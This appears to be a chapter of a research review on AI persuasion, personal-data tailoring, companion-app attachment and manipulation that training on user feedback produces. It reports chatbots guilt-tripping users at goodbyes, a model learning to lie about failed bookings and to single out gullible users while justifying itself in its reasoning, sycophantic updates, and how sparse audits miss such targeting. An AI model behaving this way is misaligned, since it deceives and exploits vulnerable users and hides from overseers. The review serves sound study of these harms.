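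### The largest test

In the 2025 *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the same models with and without personal data, using three methods. The simplest added the participant's initial rating of the issue, and their written explanation of it, to the chatbot's instructions. In the second, they trained models on past conversations together with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each participant. In the third, they gave the same data to the model that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies.

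Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the studies, which is less than half the gain from telling the models to use facts.

This is the best estimate so far of what having such data in advance adds to a political conversation. The 0.43 points don't measure the full effect of fitting a message to a person, because the plain chatbot could also adapt during the conversation. If a participant wrote that the tax would hurt poor families, the chatbot could answer that worry without having read about it beforehand.

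It is harder to say how much adaptation itself contributes. Adaptation may partly explain why conversations persuaded people more than a 200-word text by the same model, but the conversations were also longer and contained more arguments. A study could isolate adaptation by having the chatbot work through a fixed list of arguments with one group and choose its arguments for another group based on their replies, keeping the number and length of messages the same for both.

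*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compares persuaders who were told the state of mind of the person they had to win over with persuaders who weren't. An informed persuader could, for example, mention a benefit of a proposal that the other person hadn't seen. The paper concludes that models can persuade people without planning around what those people know and want. If so, a chatbot's success in persuading someone doesn't show that it understood them.

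### Why small studies disagree

A rule of thumb gives the number of people an experiment needs in each group:

n = 16 × variance ÷ difference²

The number of people needed in each group is about 16 times the variance (the square of the standard deviation), divided by the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. With this many people, an experiment has about an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For that 80% chance, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the measured difference. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and doubling that, because chance affects both groups, gives about 16.

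If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the variance is 625, and 16 × 625 = 10,000.

| True difference | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10,000 ÷ 100 | 100 |
| 5 points | 10,000 ÷ 25 | 400 |
| 1 point | 10,000 ÷ 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 points | 10,000 ÷ 0.25 | 40,000 |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so an effect one-twentieth of the size needs 400 times as many. Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for people's starting opinions, which lowers the variance, or by showing several messages to the same person, as Caffier and colleagues did. Neither method changes this ratio.

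Suppose personalisation adds half a point and many teams test it with 100 people per group. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so a result has to be about 7 points in either direction to be significant. About one team in twenty will get a significant result. Those teams will report an effect around fourteen times too large, and roughly a third of them will report that personalisation backfires. The other teams will find no significant effect, and some may conclude that there isn't one. If journals prefer significant results, readers will see far too many large effects.

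The key comparison in the debate experiment was between two groups of 150 people. By the same rule, a comparison of that size can reliably detect differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, which is 8 points on the scale in the table. It would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one in the *Science* experiments. The two results are compatible, since the corrected interval includes both small and large benefits.

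Sample size doesn't explain every disagreement, because the studies also used different data and measured different things.

| Study | Data used | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, iPhone ads | Personality trait | Ad for the opposite type | Preference for the matching ad on three traits out of four |
| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six demographic facts | Same model without the facts | Odds of agreement up 49%, not significant |
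| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Same models without the data | +0.43 pp |
| Caffier and colleagues, first study | Four demographic facts | Generic posts | No detectable gain in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, second study | Four demographic facts | Generic posts | +2.6% of a 10-cent bonus |

Extraverts may prefer ads written for extraverts even if knowing their age does not help a chatbot change their political opinions. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) make a similar point about their own earlier study, in which tailoring political messages to demographic facts did not make them more persuasive. The study used one model and one way of prompting it, and they call the result a possible "lower bound" for what such models could do.

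Demographic facts may also be of little use for personalising an argument. Knowing that someone is 55 and votes Conservative gives little indication of which argument for a sugar tax would convince them, and no information about personal details such as their family.

### What a chatbot can find out

A chatbot may be able to work out more useful facts for itself. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the British AI Security Institute's review of its own research, describes a guessing game that tested how well people and models draw inferences from a conversation. Across 5,060 conversations, people guessed correctly 53% of the time, the best standard model about 57%, and a specially trained model up to 74%.

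Ordinary chatbots were thus only slightly better than people, and most of the advantage came from training. Anyone who tests only a model's standard version could underestimate what a company might achieve by training one for this purpose.

Guessing facts about a person correctly doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more persuasive, though. The human debaters who received six correct facts about their opponents did no better than those who received none. Better inference would matter mainly if it revealed something more useful than the facts experimenters have supplied so far.

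A chatbot can also get people to volunteer information. In *Power of Words* (2025), a study of 84 people, chatbots tried to draw out specific private details without revealing that aim. Deliberate communication strategies tripled the rate at which people disclosed these details. A version that changed its strategy during the conversation succeeded 73.3% of the time, and participants did not detect what it was doing. Gausen describes games with 16,000 people who had a financial or other incentive to keep information from an AI partner, but the AI systems were still better than people at extracting it.

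The information also doesn't have to come from the conversation. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can search. When it answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, it matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate was that each would take a person 30 hours to compile. In one case, the agent exposed an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships. In another, it worked out a home address from the letters and numbers in a family's email domain.

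A person's affair or estranged relative reveals much more about their vulnerabilities than their age group or party affiliation does. These studies show that AI has made such facts easier to find, but they did not test whether a chatbot that knows them is more persuasive. Someone could also use these facts for blackmail, a form of coercion that requires no skill at persuasion.

### What memory could change

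Many chatbots can now store information from one conversation and use it in later ones. After six months, the pharmacy's chatbot might have stored that a customer distrusts cheap medicines, sleeps badly before visiting her mother and usually gives in at the third request. The experiments described above gave models at most an opinion, a short explanation and a few demographic facts.

Memory would let an AI system track which arguments worked on someone over repeated conversations and improve its next attempt, whereas in a single conversation it would have to guess. It could also wait for a moment when the person is vulnerable. Gausen raises the concern that an AI system could use what it learned through a relationship to persuade someone more effectively, but this effect has not been measured.

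Memory could also make a chatbot less persuasive if the details it uses are out of date or belong to someone else. For example, the chatbot might refer to a husband who has since left the customer, or mix up two family members who share an account. The donation studies suggest that a message tailored to the wrong person can be less persuasive than one with no personalisation.

To test the effect of memory, researchers could let people use a chatbot for some months and then randomly decide whether it may use what it has stored about them when it makes a recommendation. The third group, whose chatbot uses someone else's profile, is harder to include. Participants may not notice the wrong profile in a single conversation, but they would notice if the chatbot mentioned a divorce that wasn't theirs. Researchers could instead give this group's chatbot accurate but irrelevant memories, such as the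 person's favourite films. This would show whether people respond to the content of the memories or to the feeling that the chatbot knows them.

The eight-week experiment on basic income was long enough for a study of this kind, but it compared hidden persuasion with none, so it can't show what remembering added. Only companies hold years of stored conversations with real users, and they could run such a test within their products. (Limits on what they may store and use belong with the countermeasures.)

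### People the averages leave out

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If personal data added 20 points for one person in fifty and nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly the average gain the *Science* experiments found.

Those few might be recently bereaved, addicted to gambling or in the early stages of dementia. Most experiments recruit from websites where people take surveys for money. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that such participants differ from the general population and know they are in an experiment. In Shen and colleagues' study of conversations about everyday questions, 72% of participants used AI frequently or daily. The group was also wary of sharing personal information or relying on AI for advice, and people like these may be among the hardest to exploit.

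By the rule of thumb, 25 vulnerable people per group would be enough to detect a 20-point effect, if researchers knew whom to recruit. The larger obstacle is that exploiting a person's vulnerability could harm them. Researchers could reduce that risk by having the chatbot argue for something the person wants, such as keeping a medical appointment, and comparing its effect with and without access to the worries the person had mentioned. They could also ask participants in ordinary experiments about loneliness, debt and recent losses, and decide before collecting the data which groups to compare. A later section covers the separate question of whether models can learn in training to single out susceptible users.

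## Testing for emotional exploitation and attachment

Most persuasion experiments last minutes and measure what people believe or choose. A companion app can affect someone in ways that such tests miss. Suppose a recently divorced man talks to a companion every evening. After six months he has stopped seeing his friends and gets anxious when the app is down, though he may believe nothing false and no single message may have changed his mind. The app influences him through his relationship with the chatbot. The possible harm is dependence, meaning that he keeps using the app even though it does him little good or crowds out things he values more.

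Emotional attachment to a chatbot doesn't form in one conversation, so researchers can't test for dependence in one. They can use a single conversation to test a tactic that works at a particular moment, such as a guilt trip when a user says goodnight. The tactic and the attachment can also occur separately, since an app can guilt-trip someone who has just installed it, and people can grow attached to a chatbot that never pressures them to stay.

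### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A goodbye is a good moment to look for emotional exploitation, because the user has just said they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Many of the companies behind these apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they gain when people stay longer.

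The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. They found farewells in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, one of the oldest chatbots, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and in the longest ones more than half of users said goodbye.

In the main audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with an app and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps, and two of them classified the replies by hand, with high agreement. They found a manipulative tactic in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

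The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish (374 of 1,000 replies). Across all six apps, the figure is 31%.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Asks questions that press for an answer | 20% |
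| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back, or refuses permission to go | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

These are rates per farewell, not per conversation. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes receive such a reply, the tactics appear in about 4% of conversations, though the share is higher for the people who talk longest. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A character written as a jealous lover might grab the user's arm as part of the story, and some users may have chosen that character for its jealousy. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions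 or from training, which can produce behavior nobody intended.

### Whether the tactics work

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Everyone then had to say goodbye, and Jessie gave a randomly assigned reply. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The control reply wished the person a calm and peaceful day, and each of the other replies used one of five tactics. The study did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye.

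In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a fictional app gave one of the same five replies or a curt neutral one. They then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
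| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper reports that the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is this large because hardly anyone stayed after the neutral reply. The most effective tactic added only about 80 seconds and three or four messages.

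Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while the other tactics drew extra messages partly by making people angry. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 43% of people had replied politely. One participant told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". In the same conversations, 75% of people said again that they were leaving, so some of the extra messages were further attempts to end the conversation.

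The neutral reply also closed the conversation, whereas most of the manipulative ones left the user something to answer, which can delay people from leaving even without emotional pressure. A control reply that ended with an ordinary question, such as whether to save the conversation, would show how much of the effect came from emotional pressure and how much from an unfinished exchange.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether "one more thing" works better after a longer conversation. It worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, so it doesn't seem to need a relationship. Guilt explained none of the effects in the first experiment, but it may have more effect on someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year than on someone who met it 15 minutes ago.

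Users' displeasure only partly protects them from these tactics. Restraint and emotional neglect made people more likely to want to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. "One more thing" had no significant effect on any of these, although people still rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that dropped only the tactics its customers complained about could therefore keep the most effective one.

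### Four weeks with a friend-like chatbot

Studying attachment requires repeated contact between people and an AI system. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. The trial recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished.

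The researchers used a steering vector to control how friend-like the chatbot was. A steering vector is a list of numbers, which they added to the model's internal activity as it ran. Adding the vector made the model warmer, funnier and more likely to claim feelings and experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model formal and tool-like. They scaled the vector to create five settings, from −1 (most tool-like) to +1 (most friend-like). Participants could not undo the setting by asking the chatbot to behave differently, whereas users can often override a personality that a developer sets with a prompt.

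The trial also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a companion trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first conversation, people found the friend-like versions 11 points more engaging than the tool-like ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the tool-like versions more engaging. They never found the friend-like versions more helpful.

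By contrast, the friend-like versions increased attachment. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. The friend-like versions raised this rating by 6 points on average, and the difference grew slightly over time. Sadness increased in every group by an average of about 2 points a week, though most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Participants also felt less and less understood by the chatbot, which one would not expect if they were becoming closer friends with it.

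Attachment peaked at the +0.5 setting rather than with the most friend-like version, which put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The typical 2025 release scored about +0.3, and newer models tended to be more friend-like than older ones.

Memory made little difference to attachment, although participants clearly noticed it. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the friend-like versions seemed about 13 points more personalised than the tool-like ones on a 100-point scale. This is some of the first experimental evidence on what memory adds to a relationship, but a month of ten-minute chats involves far less interaction than years of use.

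### Saying goodbye at the end of the trial

After the last session, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. In the four-week trial, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their odds of doing so were 2.02 times those of people who had only one conversation, which implies that about 28% of the single-conversation group said goodbye.

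The difference between 44% after a month of daily conversations and 28% after a single conversation suggests that repeated contact strengthens attachment, since ordinary politeness should affect both groups. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the trials, and people who sign up for a month of conversations may differ from those who agree to one.

The goodbyes are also weaker evidence for an effect of friendliness than for an effect of repeated contact. On average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to friend-like versions than to tool-like ones, because the coldest version received many goodbyes too. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others, perhaps because some had hoped for a kinder ending.

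### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually occur together, but a gambler may keep going to the casino long after the slot machines have stopped being fun, and someone who loved a concert may not want to go to another for months.

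For each participant, the researchers compared the trend in liking (how engaging and likeable the chatbot seemed) with the trend in wanting (sadness when the week's conversations ended).

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

The 23% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed a pattern that resembles dependence. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a friend-like version rather than a tool-like one. When they also discussed personal matters instead of policy, it was one more for every 11.

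The 23% is based only on the direction of each trend, so it doesn't estimate how many people became dependent. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in serious trouble. Sadness at an ending is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can feel sad when a holiday ends without being addicted to holidays. The friend-like versions raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by 6 points, which is closer to what the theory means by wanting. But the researchers paid participants to turn up, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have kept returning by choice.

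The vector that made the model more friend-like also made it more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may be due to flattery rather than warmth.

Friend-like versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on longer-term emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social contact), and the margins of error were small enough to rule out more than a slight average effect. People who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Judging by the comparison with the one-conversation trial, this was because the policy group had improved rather than the personal group getting worse.

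Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where the friend-like versions have their largest advantage. Kirk and colleagues warn, as does Gausen, that training on these short-term preferences could favour features that people come to like less.

### Loneliness and who chooses to use a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. An early version of the paper reported some benefits from voice, but the revised version reported no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness, contact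 with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

But participants who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. They chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries also leaves cause and effect unclear. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, young people were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium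 rating than a high or low one.

An invented example shows how strongly self-selection can affect such figures. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones and a fifth of the others use an AI companion. That makes 150 lonely users and 140 who aren't lonely, so 52% of users are lonely, compared with 21% of non-users, even though the companions have had no effect on anyone. If the companions then cured 30 users of their loneliness, 41% of users would still be lonely, about twice the share among non-users, so a survey could make a helpful product look harmful.

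Some evidence suggests that AI companions help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The sample was self-selected in the app's favour, because most people disappointed by Replika would have stopped using it.

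The Oxford trial found no benefit, but this doesn't contradict these results. Kirk and colleagues compared versions of a chatbot with each other and recruited ordinary adults, so their trial could not show what a companion chatbot does for a lonely person who would otherwise have nobody to talk to.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Trials of this size can't rule out rare harms. If none of 2,000 participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 3 in 2,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, 15,000 of ten million users would be harmed. The Oxford trial also included only adults and gave them a button to report harm, whereas the best-known court cases concern teenagers using chatbots alone.

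Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.ai character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In her complaint, she described a romantic and sexual relationship in which the character told him it loved him. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, so no jury decided in these cases whether a chatbot had caused a death.

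The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his suicide. Raine had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. His parents alleged that OpenAI had put engagement ahead of suicide prevention. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, and several more families and users sued it that month.

Testing only companion apps would miss most people who seek company from AI, because they use general-purpose chatbots. In a survey before the Oxford trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose AI and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

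Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports on a paper arguing that extensive chatbot use can be linked to "severe negative outcomes", including suicide. Chat records can show what a system wrote to someone in crisis and whether it encouraged them to seek help. But to establish how often chatbots cause such outcomes, researchers would also need to know how similar people fare without them, which chat records can't show. Even without that figure, a company can decide that its chatbot shouldn't encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

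### Telling attachment from exploitation

Attachment to a chatbot isn't a harm in itself. People become attached to their dogs and grieve for them, and a widower may sensibly prefer a chatbot's company to spending the evening alone. When the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app, users described something like grief. This reaction shows that they were attached, but not that anyone had exploited them.

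Exploitation means using a person's attachment to steer them, for example into staying online or paying for a subscription when they would otherwise have chosen not to. It is hard to distinguish from attachment alone because the same warmth can both comfort users and keep them from leaving. Measuring time spent in the app doesn't separate the two, since people also spend hours with good friends.

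An experiment could separate them by varying warmth and the tactic independently. Each evening for two months, participants would set a time at which they meant to stop. Some would use a friend-like chatbot and others a tool-like one, and half of each group would sometimes get a "one more thing" message when they said goodbye. With invented numbers, the average overrun might be:

| Chatbot | Without the tactic | With the tactic | Added by the tactic |
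|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-like | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Friend-like | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 12 minutes |

In this example, the tactic is four times as effective with the friend-like chatbot. If weekly questions showed that it also worked best on the most attached participants, that would be good evidence that it exploited the relationship. If the tactic instead added 3 minutes in both rows, it would be a nuisance that works on anyone. The comparison of 5-minute and 15-minute conversations suggests that it might be.

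People can have good reasons for staying up later than they planned, so doing so doesn't prove harm. The researchers would also need to ask participants the next day whether they were glad they had stayed, and to track their sleep, spending and time with friends. If the tactic kept people online longer, and they regretted it and their lives got no better, it would be hard to defend as companionship.

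Researchers could test for dependence by giving a random half of participants a break of several weeks from the app. Distress in the first few days would be ambiguous, because people miss things that are good for them as well as things they are addicted to. The later weeks would be more informative. People who had depended on the app without benefiting from it should recover, sleep better or see more of their friends, while those it had helped should stay lonelier than the participants who kept using it.

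A company whose app already uses such tactics could test them more safely by switching them off for a random half of its users. If those users left when they meant to and were just as satisfied with the app months later, the tactics had been benefiting the company rather than its users.

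## Tracing manipulation that nobody asked for

A companion app may press users to stay even though nobody told it to. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the farewell tactics they recorded came from developers' instructions or from training, but training alone could produce them. When training rewards clicks, time spent or approval, a model can raise its score by giving better answers or by doing anything else that makes people click, stay or approve. That includes changing the people themselves, if the model is able to.

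### From picking videos to writing replies

Researchers first studied this problem in recommender systems, the programs that pick the next video or post. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series. Viewers may then keep watching because they have already put hours into it, not because they enjoy it. The system can learn to do this without an engineer designing it, because it tries many recommendations and training reinforces whichever ones keep people watching.

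A language model writes a new reply for each person, whereas a recommender can only choose among things that other people have made. The model has also learned from a vast amount of text that includes plenty of manipulation, and its users often tell it what worries them. Companies also have reasons to train language models on users' reactions. For example, a user's thumbs-up is free, while the annotators hired to rate replies have to be paid.

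### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns from such ratings. In four settings, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the cycle.

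| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

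The model picked up these habits within a few rounds. But every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style chats with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and only these users approved of harmful encouragement. When they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not reveal that these users were gullible, which shows that it could learn to use other cues.

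The researchers also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. This doesn't show that the model believed the excuse, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its replies. But a reviewer who read the reasoning could be reassured by it.

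The manipulation was difficult to remove. Williams and colleagues had another model discard harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce manipulation in the therapy-style chats. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the manipulation to begin with.

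These results come from small models in 2024, although Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers designed the susceptible users so that manipulating them would be rewarded, so the experiment shows that a model can find and exploit such users, but not how many real people are like them. Williams and colleagues point to a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' ratings taught models to convince the annotators that wrong answers were right.

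### Why a few susceptible people are enough

A made-up example illustrates why a model would single out 2% of its users. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of them susceptible to manipulation. All users approve of honest replies 60% of the time. Susceptible users approve of manipulative replies 90% of the time, and the rest approve of them 20% of the time.

| Strategy | Approvals from the 20 | Approvals from the 980 | Approval rate |
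|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 12 | 588 | 60% |
| Manipulate everyone | 18 | 196 | 21.4% |
| Manipulate only the susceptible | 18 | 588 | 60.6% |

A model that can't tell its users apart does best by being honest. One that can tell them apart does best by manipulating the 20. It doesn't need to be certain about anyone, either. If *p* is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, manipulating that user pays when

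0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0.6

which is true when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Anything that helps the model guess who is susceptible, such as a stored history of past conversations, makes it easier to pass that threshold. Paid annotators are safer in this respect because the model usually knows nothing about them. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

The overall gain is only 0.6 percentage points. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes in the section on personalisation, a company would need more than 100,000 users in each group to detect a difference that small, and the difference would look like an improvement. Training can find the strategy much more easily, because the gap between 60% and 90% among susceptible users is large enough to show up in a few dozen conversations with the strategy and a few dozen without it.

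Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of conversations and recognises manipulation whenever it occurs. If every user talks equally often and the model manipulates the susceptible ones every time, 2% of conversations are manipulative. The chance that a sample of 50 includes no manipulative conversations is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If the model manipulates susceptible users in only one conversation in 20, just 0.1% of all conversations are manipulative.

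| Conversations read | Chance of missing it, if 2% are manipulative | Chance of missing it, if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 95% |
| 150 | 5% | 86% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 61% |

An auditor who finds one bad conversation in 50 may dismiss it as an accident. Reading only conversations with susceptible users would reveal the pattern almost immediately, but the auditor would first have to know which cues the model uses to identify those users.

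### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tried training on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained the chatbot partly to score well on that prediction. The version that gave this score the most weight earned 28% more hearts from real users than the ordinary version, a rise from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

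That version had also learned to say "bye" more often, in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The chatbot sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to people who weren't leaving. Its reward for hearts led it to push users away, unlike companion apps that profit from time spent and discourage users from leaving. Both tactics can result from whatever the developer measures, without any wish to keep or lose users.

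Saying goodbye too often is mostly a nuisance. The experiment confirms that a chatbot can learn to game real users' reactions, but it doesn't show that the chatbot targets vulnerable people, because Han and colleagues broke down their results by topic, not by how susceptible the users were. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a targeted tactic would probably do the most harm.

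A later Meta project avoided training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter. They used these signals only to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging.

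This gives the developers a cleaner signal, but the aim is still engagement. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public raised it, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The exception, the twelfth version, shows that a better score does not always mean more engagement. The model that predicted annotators' judgements rated this version's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, but real users engaged with it less.

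In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) partly answer the question of whether users' ratings would reward anything worse than flattery. They used an automated tool to search conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that weren't really their own. In some, Claude agreed that a user was being persecuted. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

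Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true even when they had apparently adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were below average when people had acted on Claude's judgement or sent its messages, which many of them regretted. Training a model on a thumbs-up given before the regret sets in would reinforce the replies that led to it. Users rated whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

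Companies rarely train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose one. Its choices supported users' disempowerment about as often as a random pick would have. Training with it would therefore not have made the problem much worse on these prompts, but would not have fixed it either.

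### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of unintended flattery occurred in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", none of which OpenAI had intended.

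The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Because several things changed at once, researchers can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

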